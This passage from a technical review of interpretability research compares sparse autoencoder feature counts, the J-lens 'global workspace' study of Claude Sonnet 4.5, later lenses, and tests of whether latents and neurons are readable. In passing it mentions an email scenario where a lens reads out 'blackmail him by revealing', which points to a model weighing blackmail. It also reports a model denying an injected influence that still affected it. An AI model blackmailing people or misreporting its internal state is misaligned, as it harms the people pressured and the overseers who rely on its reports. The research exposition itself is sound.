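The findings that "only 30% of features are shared" and that "about 70% persist" are compatible because they describe dictionaries of very different sizes. Comparing dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained with different seeds, Paulo and Belrose found 42% of features in common, and Peng and colleagues found 54%. Both groups found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew and, in most cases, as k rose.

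Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the matching rules. Paulo and Belrose counted a match only if comparing detecting vectors and comparing directions both gave a feature the same partner. Peng and colleagues compared only directions and looked for the largest possible number of matches, which is more lenient. The models also differed. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, whereas Paulo and Belrose decomposed a language model's activations token by token. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption of first letters increased with dictionary size, whereas the embedding models had their best results with the largest dictionaries.

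Latents with matching directions can also detect different things. The "a" latent at 2,048 had almost the same direction as the one at 131,072, so it would most likely count as a match at 0.7. Yet it missed three quarters of the words starting with "ab". Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when latents fired, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 between their strengths across all the texts. Persistence at 4,096 latents fell from 73% to 60% for Gemini and from 69% to 66% for Nemotron. These are still majorities, and they are the more relevant figures for naming concepts.

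Researchers disagree about whether smaller or larger dictionaries contain the basic units. Leask and colleagues broke the latents of a large SAE into parts resembling those of a small one, while Peng and colleagues broke the latents of a small SAE into those of a large one. One latent in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent SAE fired on the word "transform", on the Transformers films and on electrical transformers. Their largest SAE had separate latents for these meanings, and they combined 17 of its directions to approximate the original latent's direction with a similarity of 0.975. They used the largest SAE's directions as proxies for the true features, which assumes that it had separated those features correctly.

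Writing one set of directions in terms of the other doesn't show which set the network uses. The larger dictionary is more convincing for "transform", because its latents separate unrelated meanings, but the smaller one is more convincing for "blue square". A dictionary can be too small for some features and, at the same k, too sparse for others, so the same SAE could make both kinds of error.

A latent that reappears across seeds, dictionary sizes and training texts is a much better candidate for a feature of the network than one that appears once. Reappearance is not proof, because the same error can occur in every run. A latent that appears only once may still detect something real but rare.

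### Curved features and the number of latents

All these comparisons count directions, but some things that networks represent don't fit along a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues, which describes a cluster of GPT-2 latents that together reconstruct the days of the week as a circle. A researcher could count this as one circular feature or as several separate ones.

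*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats such cases with a more general version of the basic equation. Each feature has its own subspace of one or more dimensions, and its values may form a curve or surface (a manifold) in that subspace. An activation is still a sum of a few active features. When SAEs with an L1 penalty learned to reconstruct points on a circle, adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly. The SAEs "tiled" the circle, with each latent covering a piece of it.

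The geometry explains why the gains are small but don't run out. Take a circle of radius 1 and space $n$ directions evenly around it. If only one latent can be active, each point has to use the nearest direction, and the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n} .$$

If two latents can be active, three directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, so the error gives no reason to add a fourth. But the average sum of the strengths, which the L1 penalty measures, is

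$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n} ,$$

and this continues to fall towards 1:

| Directions on the circle | Variance left unexplained, one active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 8.7% | 1.10 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

A larger dictionary can therefore split one circular feature into 12 or 24 latents without adding a new feature. These latents may be easy to label, because each responds to a particular stretch of the circle. Days of the week have a natural limit of seven latents, but a quantity with many values, such as a token's position in a line of text, could take up far more if the network stores it along a curve.

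Latents that tile a curve also compete with latents for rare features. Suppose that the circular feature is active on 1% of tokens and that only one latent can describe it at a time. Going from 24 to 25 directions on the circle then reduces the average error by about 0.0000045 per token. A new latent for a separate feature of strength 1 reduces the average error by that feature's frequency, so the 25th direction reduces it more if the separate feature occurs less than once in about 225,000 tokens.

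Peng and colleagues also looked for evidence that ordinary features can form a curve together. They took the embeddings of all 366 dates of the year and kept only the strengths of 12 latents related to months. A two-dimensional plot of these strengths showed much the same curved arrangement as the original embeddings, although it didn't use the latents' directions. Eight latents for colors gave a similar result for 374 colors. The curve of dates could therefore come from, for example, a January feature that fades as a February feature grows.

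These latents were chosen by inspection, and the same result would be expected if the SAE had divided one continuous curve into segments, because latents for neighboring segments would be active on neighboring dates. The plots therefore don't show whether the embedding model has 12 month features or one feature for the time of year, and counting the SAE's latents would give 12 in either case.

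## Counting the concepts in one activation with different instruments

The number of concepts active in a single activation is as hard to determine as the number in a whole dictionary. The count from a TopK SAE is the k that its designers chose. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a measured count in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They described the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fixed dictionary that has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, and found that about 25 of these directions were active at a time in the middle layers. This is better than choosing k by convention, but it counts active directions, which are not the same as concepts.

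### A direction for every token

Gurnee and colleagues compute the directions with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They start from the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and work out how a tiny change to it would alter the final activation at the same position and at every later one. For tiny changes this effect is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. They average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

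$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right] .$$

They then multiply $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that holds every token's output vector. Row $w$ of the product $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for token $w$. Moving the activation slightly along this vector raises, on average, the model's score for that token, either immediately or later in the text.

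Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the gradients of the score for "France" in three passages were $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$. Their average is $(2, 0)$. Raising the first number makes "France" more likely in every passage, so its effect remains, while the effect of the second number changes sign and cancels out.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the Jacobian and compares an activation directly with the output vectors. It works well in late layers, but the J-lens also gives readable results in earlier ones. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high among the J-lens tokens in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the model's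 answer changed from 8 to 6. So at least some of the directions correspond to steps in the model's reasoning, which makes them worth counting.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors form an overcomplete dictionary. Together they can span the whole activation space, so any activation can be written as a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be combined, to separate what the vectors describe well from what they don't. They define the J-space as the set of all sums of $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative strengths. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it, which they approximate with gradient pursuit. The remainder is its non-J-space component.

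The size of the component depends on $k$. With the earlier toy dictionary of $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the J-space for $k = 1$ consists of three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to the activation $(3, 1)$ is $(3, 0)$, which leaves 10% of the squared length outside the J-space. For $k = 2$, the same activation lies entirely inside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues call $k$ "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments. They usually keep it at 25 or less because they found about 25 vectors active. They set $k$ to 16 when splitting concept vectors into two parts, and to 10 when removing the strongest vectors from the activation.

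In an appendix they give a formal definition, which makes it possible to compare J-spaces from different versions of the method. Let $d_F(x)$ be the distance from an activation $x$ to the nearest point in a J-space $F$. The difference between two J-spaces $F$ and $G$ is then

$$\Delta(F, G) = \sqrt{\,\mathbb{E}\big[(d_F(x) - d_G(x))^2\big]} ,$$

averaged over the activations that the model actually produces. (The formulas in the appendix use spans, which would allow negative strengths, while the accompanying text requires non-negative ones. For $(2, -1)$ and $k = 2$ in the toy dictionary, the distance is 0 under the first reading and 1 under the second.)

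Under this definition, two J-spaces with no vectors in common can be practically identical if they leave similar errors. This is sensible for comparing regions of activation space, but it doesn't settle which concepts are active or how many, because two equivalent J-spaces could describe the same activation with different words and different numbers of words.

### Occupancy

To measure how many J-lens vectors are active, Gurnee and colleagues add them to the reconstruction and record how much each addition improves it. Even a meaningless direction improves the fit a little, and the improvement is larger if the algorithm can pick the best direction from a large set. With 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, for example, the best match for an activation would account for about 0.5% of its squared length on average, and the best 25 together for 8–9%. Counting every vector that improves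 the fit would therefore greatly overestimate how many are active.

They therefore run the same procedure with an equally large set of random directions. The occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors after which adding another improves the reconstruction less than adding a random direction does. In Sonnet 4.5, occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers, then rose to a plateau with a median of about 25 between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. It also varied with the text.

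At the median occupancy, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the random directions did. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the J-space component as never more than 10% of the total variance, but the reconstruction may explain somewhat more, because the measurement subtracts what random directions explain. Either way, most of the activation lies outside the J-space.

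Occupancy has an advantage over a fixed k because nobody chooses the number directly, and it can differ between layers and texts. But it depends on the control. Random directions matched to those in which activations vary most would be harder to beat, and would probably give a lower count. The rule also leaves out any concept too weak to improve the fit more than chance would.

### The word-list test

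Gurnee and colleagues point out that several J-lens vectors may together represent one broader concept. To study this, they gave the model lists of 80 comma-separated words. At each comma, they ranked all tokens by J-lens score and counted a list word as present if it reached the top 25 in any of the middle layers. Unlike occupancy, this measure involves no sparse decomposition, and the 25 is only a rank cutoff.

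When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few commas, including words the model had not yet read. Each layer's top-25 ranking can hold only 25 words, so they must have been spread over several layers. The study sampled 14 layers in this range, for a total of up to 350 places.

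The top tokens included words the model hadn't read, so they aren't a memory of the list. After the single word "shark", they included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, nearly all of them were animal words. The simplest explanation is that the model represents the category, and that the J-lens vectors of its members all point partly in that direction. Counting tokens would then give dozens of items for one idea. When the list changed from animals to colors, a single color displaced most of the animals, which also suggests that the category appears and disappears as a unit.

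Another experiment suggests that the limit depends on what the model is doing as well as on the number of items. The model copied a sentence while instructed to concentrate on two other things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict (46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control). When one was a concept and the other an arithmetic problem, the concept and the answer shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer also appeared in only 72% of responses, compared with 95% in the control. A count taken at one token could therefore miss something the model represents at the next.

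### Why 25 active vectors are not 25 concepts

Some of the 25 are probably duplicates. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain that inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they note that 25 is far above most estimates of human working memory, which are around three or four items. They suspect that the method inflates the number, because several tokens may describe different aspects of one object or scene.

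Duplicates are easy to find. The top J-lens tokens for an SAE latent about numerical limits included "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím", a fragment of the word in other languages. If a concept's direction lies between two token vectors, a sparse decomposition may need both, just as an activation along $d_3$ needs $d_1$ and $d_2$ when $d_3$ is missing from the dictionary.

Other concepts appear only as fragments, or not at all, because they have no token of their own. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study whether AI could be conscious argue, in the same commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, that this could make the J-lens count too low. The model might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, but the single token "dog" can't express that difference.

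These two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger. There is also noise. Gurnee and colleagues report that the top tokens are usually understandable in the middle layers, but they can't make sense of the tokens at some positions.

A list of active tokens also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider's legs or eight spiders. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space component contains information about which entity fills which role, by training classifiers on the J-space component of activations from open models and, for comparison, on random subspaces. The random subspaces generally did better. Across a wide range of classifier settings, the best accuracy with the J-space component was 64.5%, compared with 67.8–72.4% with random subspaces. At one layer of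 Gemma 3 12B, the two were tied at about 32%. The J-space component therefore doesn't seem especially rich in information about roles, so even a perfect count of its concepts would leave out part of what the model represents about them.

The J-lens also favors certain kinds of feature. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that it selects directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. Measurements on open models supported this, as the lens was better than other linear methods at finding slowly changing features linked to the output. The count may therefore omit features that matter only for the next processing step.

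### How much a small component can matter

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space component matters despite containing so little of the variance. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with $k = 16$ to split the resulting concept vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part had a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder had about 93%.

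They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it. While the model processed the prompt, they exchanged the vector of the item it would have chosen for that of another item, using either part or the pure J-lens vectors. The table gives the share of trials in which the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

| Vectors exchanged | New item in the top five |
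|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Part of this difference arises because the test scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is almost as long as the whole. Scaling both to the same length therefore strengthens the J-space part nearly four times relative to the remainder. The result shows that the J-space part points in a much more effective direction, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

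The J-lens method selects vectors for their effect on output tokens, so it is also not very surprising that they affect what the model names. A second experiment, on reasoning, is more informative. It used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. The researchers estimated a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, from the average activation over prompts that imply it. They then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder, using $k = 25$. The J-space part had roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping this part for that of another concept changed the answer to the one implied by the new concept in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping pure J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

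Some of the remainder's effect could have come from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space. To check, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens components at their original values while exchanging the remainder. This reduced the remainder's effect from 28% to 6%, and from 5% to zero in the naming experiment.

The remainder matters more for other tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it labeled the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But when prompted to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had another representation of the language that the replacement didn't change.

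Pranav Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, reports a related result in a forum comment. He split concept vectors in the same way on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and injected each part into the activations. When he injected the non-J-space part, the model generated text denying that anything had been injected, but he found that this part still had a causal effect. So a model can be influenced by things it cannot report.

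These experiments also show that variance explained is a poor guide to which concepts matter. An ordinary SAE minimizes squared error, so its training gives most weight to the components that make up most of the activation. But when the model named a concept, most of the effect came from a component with only 6–7% of the variance, and when it used a concept in a further step of reasoning, most of the effect came from one with roughly 10–15%.

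### Tests on open models

Neel Nanda (2026), who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. With two junior researchers, he reproduced its main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 passages to compute the J-lens. He thinks the model has a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens is a useful but imperfect approximation of it. He considers it highly unlikely that the concepts in this memory correspond one to one with tokens. For example, a model that splits numbers into single digits probably still has a direction for twenty-two.

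The replication also shows that the count depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and four of these often appeared when the genre or context of a sentence was unclear. They mean "what meaning", "this sentence" and, in two versions, "what does it mean". Pushing activations away from these tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context, although Nanda calls this result preliminary. If the four tokens do represent one state of uncertainty, the J-lens counts it four times in Qwen and might miss it in a model without such tokens.

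The LessWrong post *J-Lens* describes a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested. Increasing the number of passages from 30 to 150 made almost no difference, and on Sonnet 4.5 even 10 passages had been enough for the J-lens to outperform the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues had found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, which is not its purpose, but the post reports that it also did worse on a task where it should in theory do better. The J-lens has worked on models much larger than GPT-2, so there is little reason to expect an occupancy of 25 in GPT-2 or other small models.

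### Later lenses

Changing how researchers average the Jacobians changes the dictionary, and so possibly the number of concepts counted. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that relatively few pairs of positions account for most of the effect of a change in an activation. Many of these pairs link a position with itself, and others involve a few special positions. The paper proposes using only the strongest pairs and treating the rest as noise.

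The *R-lens* (2026) changes the derivative by treating some nonlinear parts of each layer as constants when working backwards through the model. This reduces the build-up of errors. Its advantage over the J-lens is greatest in early layers. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

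On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the J-lens direction did. This suggests the R-lens finds directions the models use. It also casts doubt on the near-zero occupancy count in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, which may partly reflect a failure of the J-lens in early layers, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues had left open.

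In October 2026, Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, in its *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens also includes the changes made in the R-lens and filters out tokens that appear where they make no sense. According to Anthropic, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

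The R-lens post and Anthropic's summary of the J++ lens both test whether a known concept appears in the lens's output, and neither gives an occupancy. A lens that does better on these tests could give a higher count, if it detects concepts that the J-lens missed, or a lower one, if it removes meaningless tokens. The figure of 25 therefore applies only to the original J-lens.

### Counts from other instruments

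An earlier method, SpLiCE, also used words as a fixed dictionary, but for images. Usha Bhalla and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar vectors, which lets the vectors for words serve as a dictionary for images. SpLiCE uses an L1 penalty to describe a photograph as a short list of words with non-negative weights. The length of the list depends on the penalty and on which words the user includes in the dictionary. A SpLiCE direction is CLIP's own vector for a word, whereas a J-lens vector represents an effect on what the model will output.

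Gurnee and colleagues also built the oracle lens, which describes activations with longer phrases. One language model proposes phrases for an activation, and a second turns each phrase into a direction. Least squares then gives the strength of each direction. In an email scenario where the J-lens showed only "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". The published examples have ten phrases per activation because the researchers asked for ten. A phrase can express several concepts and how they relate, so ten phrases are not comparable with ten tokens.

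The table shows what each instrument counts in one activation, or at one comma in the list tests:

| Instrument | What it counts | Number | What changes the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | Latents with the largest pre-activations | 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope | k |
| JumpReLU SAE | Latents above their thresholds | Targets such as 10, 50 or 150 in Gemma Scope 2 | Target or penalty |
| SpLiCE | Words with non-zero strength | Varies by image | Penalty, list of words |
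| J-lens, occupancy | Token vectors that improve the fit more than random ones | About 25 (median) | Vocabulary, layer, random control |
| J-lens, unrelated list | Words already read that rank in the top 25 | About 6 over the middle layers, 1–2 at one layer | Cutoff, number of layers |
| J-lens, list from one category | Words, read or unread, that rank in the top 25 | Nearly all 80 over the middle layers | Cutoff, number of layers |
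| Oracle lens | Phrases | 10 in published examples | Number requested |

SAEs and the J-lens also differ in the kinds of feature they include. Gurnee and colleagues took an SAE with a million latents, left out those that mainly promote the next token, and checked whether each remaining direction was closely aligned with a small number of J-lens vectors. At most about 15% were, depending on the layer. Many of the others concerned details of the text, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the headings in an academic paper. Nanda therefore expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, but also many more unimportant ones.

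The latents aligned with the J-space also fired less often than average, at least in the later middle layers. If 100 latents were active on a token in those layers, typically fewer than 15 would be aligned with the J-space. An SAE count of 100 and a J-lens count of 25 can therefore both be accurate for the same activation, because the J-lens doesn't count most of the 100.

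## Whether the features can be read

A list of active latents helps people only if they can tell what each latent stands for. Most SAE latents get plausible labels, and the first large studies found them far easier to label than neurons. In later control experiments, researchers got similar scores from untrained networks, which weakened the evidence that SAEs find a network's own features. In 2026 several groups also argued that neurons had been readable all along.

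### Human ratings and automated scores

Bricken and colleagues used both of the standard measures on their one-layer transformer. For the human ratings, team member Adam Jermyn scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave points for how confident he was in an explanation, how well the activity fitted it, how specific it was, and whether it also fitted the tokens that the latent or neuron promoted. The median neuron got 0 out of 14, because he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent got 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite readable. However, Jermyn was the only rater and was judging his own team's method, and the team left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were dead or extremely rare.

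For the automated score, a language model given only a latent's label predicts how strongly the latent will fire on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Bricken and colleagues used Claude both to write the labels and to make the predictions, and again found latents clearly more readable than neurons.

They also asked Claude to use the same labels to predict which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. This test is more informative about the network than the others because an SAE learns from the activations alone, without seeing how later parts of the network use them. SAE training therefore can't be the reason a label also fits the output.

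*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses automated interpretability scores to compare SAE latents with directions chosen by other methods in Pythia 70M, a small open model. The latents scored higher, and their average score barely changed with dictionary size.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Labels usually come from the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, which can make it look more specific than it is. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 passages, of which the strongest 50 are about the Golden Gate Bridge and the other 950 are about San Francisco in general. A model given the top 15 will label the latent "the Golden Gate Bridge". Testing that label on the 50 strongest passages and 50 on which the latent doesn't fire gives 100% accuracy. If the 50 active passages are instead drawn at random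 from the 1,000, only two or three will be about the bridge, and the accuracy falls to about 52%.

An earlier scoring method from OpenAI mixed the passages that most strongly activated a latent with random ones. A sparse latent is inactive on most random passages, so this mainly tests whether a label distinguishes strong activity from none. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each latent's range of activation strengths into 11 equal bands and sampled equally from each. The labels fitted stronger activity better than weaker activity, which could mean that a latent's direction is slightly off. But equal sampling still gives rare strong activity more weight than it has in ordinary text.

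Cunningham and colleagues checked for the same problem by recomputing their scores on random passages only. They concluded that the high scores did not come from relying on the strongest examples. They thought the random-only scores probably underrate sparse latents, which have little activity to predict in a random passage.

Weak activity can still be correct. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires on DNA sequences and compared it with a simple statistical rule for recognizing them. When the latent fired weakly, it was often on text that the rule did not classify as DNA. Nearly all of that text was DNA that the rule had missed, for example because spaces split the letters into groups.

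Labels can also be too broad, and the usual tests hardly penalize that. For example, a latent that fires only on citations of Supreme Court cases might be labeled "legal text". If the latent fires on half of the test passages and 2% of the other half are legal text, the label is wrong only on that 2% and scores 99%. To reveal the problem, the test would need more legal passages on which the latent doesn't fire.

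EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes a much stricter test in which a language model replaces the SAE's encoder. The model computes the strengths of the latents from their written labels, and the result is put back into the original network. If the labels were complete, the network would behave as before, except for the effects of the SAE's own reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues considered a similar test in 2023 but estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

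### Readable latents from untrained networks

None of these scores measures whether readable latents come from what the network has learned. Text is full of patterns, and an SAE could pick those up from any network whose activations preserve them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomized everything else. The third version was the model before its first training step. They also included a control that should fail, in which a trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared.

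They trained a TopK SAE with k = 32 on each network, sampled 100 latents per SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the labels. In the test, the Llama model sees a passage with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues could tell the two apart when they tried a similar comparison on their one-layer model.

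A little algebra makes the result less strange. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are already sparse sums, $x = Az$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries. If the layer multiplies them by a random matrix $W$, the output is

$$Wx = (WA)\,z .$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so an SAE can still find the same sparse structure. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments a random network with a ReLU also kept this structure, and sometimes the outputs looked even sparser than the inputs. The simplest case is a latent that fires on one particular token. A random network still turns that token into a recognizable vector, and the latent is very easy to label.

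Many of the latents from random networks were of this kind. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained model the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth. Bricken and colleagues had noticed the same thing by eye. Their shuffled network produced latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file", and the rest made little sense to them.

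So the SAEs found something different in trained networks, but the average readability score didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues point this out, and cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any one token, so an SAE can't find it just by detecting individual tokens in the input.

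### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network but randomizes part of the SAE. Its main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In the first of three controls, the decoder directions are random and fixed. In the second, they can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's detecting vectors are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder directions.

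GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each of 200 latents from up to 15 strong examples. It then used the label to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of them did, at various strengths. For BatchTopK SAEs, the average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 when the directions had to stay near their starting points. The labels from the controls also sounded convincing, and included future deadlines, measurements and words that describe kindness.

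This comparison is less damaging than it looks, for two reasons. First, requiring a similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to bring it to a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Without that freedom, the best match for a feature among 73,728 random directions in this space would have a similarity of about 0.09. The partly frozen SAE could therefore learn a good deal. Second, a label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn in this control. A latent with a random direction can therefore still get an excellent label if its encoder is well trained.

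The third control, which fixes what each latent detects, did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Learning what to detect therefore makes latents more readable. However, it is a little alarming that about 30% of random detectors score above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, because with tens of thousands of latents, many random detectors would have plausible labels.

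If a control scores almost as well as a fully trained SAE, the score can't be used to argue that the SAE has found the network's features. Suppose 90% of fully trained latents and 88% of control latents pass a readability test. Someone who starts with even odds about which kind a latent is should move only to 1.02 to 1 in favor of fully trained after learning that it passed, though the latent is still readable and may be useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and suggests that a new type of SAE should clearly beat these controls, which seems a reasonable minimum. For readability, the comparison should include the frozen encoder, the only one of the three controls that tests learned detection.

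### Comparing activity across known concepts

Researchers can also measure whether a unit responds to one thing without asking anyone to write a label. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start from texts that already have concept labels and compare how a unit's activity is distributed for each concept. Their score builds on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

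$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}\,, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q) .$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the mixture $M$ describes each of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a neuron fires on 90% of sports passages and 10% of political ones, the distance is 0.73. If the figures are 50% and 40%, it is 0.09.

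In tests on five datasets and two models, Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, SAE latents separated the concepts better than the models' own neurons did. This supports the older ratings without using a judge or the strongest examples.

A unit can separate many pairs of concepts without responding to only one concept, though. Of the ten pairs that five concepts form, a unit that fires on one concept separates four, while a unit that fires on two separates six, so a plain average over pairs would give a higher score to the less monosemantic unit. The result also depends on which concepts are in the datasets, because a latent that responds to only one of five topics may also respond to a sixth that wasn't included.

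### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, challenged the comparison with neurons itself in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image network where a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, and this circuit became the standard illustration of superposition. He now thinks they misread it. If the network had stored the car in that combination of neurons, something later in the network should read the combination back out, and he says that nothing does.

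His evidence from image models is more striking. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network used in much of this early work, had seemed readable. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural elements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition would instead suggest that smaller networks pack unrelated things together.

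The evidence for language models is rougher. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though these often have minor related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. In models like Qwen, a neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Counting poles rather than neurons makes the 90% figure somewhat easier to reach, since a neuron with one job at each sign counts as two clean poles.

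Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activity, depth in the network, and what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and someone has to decide whether those belong to the same concept. He thinks most such neurons grew from an original meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". This history is plausible, but it also shows how loosely "related" can be used. A rater who saw only the end result might well call that neuron polysemantic.

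The companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, of which Cammarata is a co-author, has firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It reports three main findings:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single mode, meaning one group of circuits in which they do the same work, or one mode that mattered far more than the others.
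- From a written description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make a neuron fire, compared with random text.

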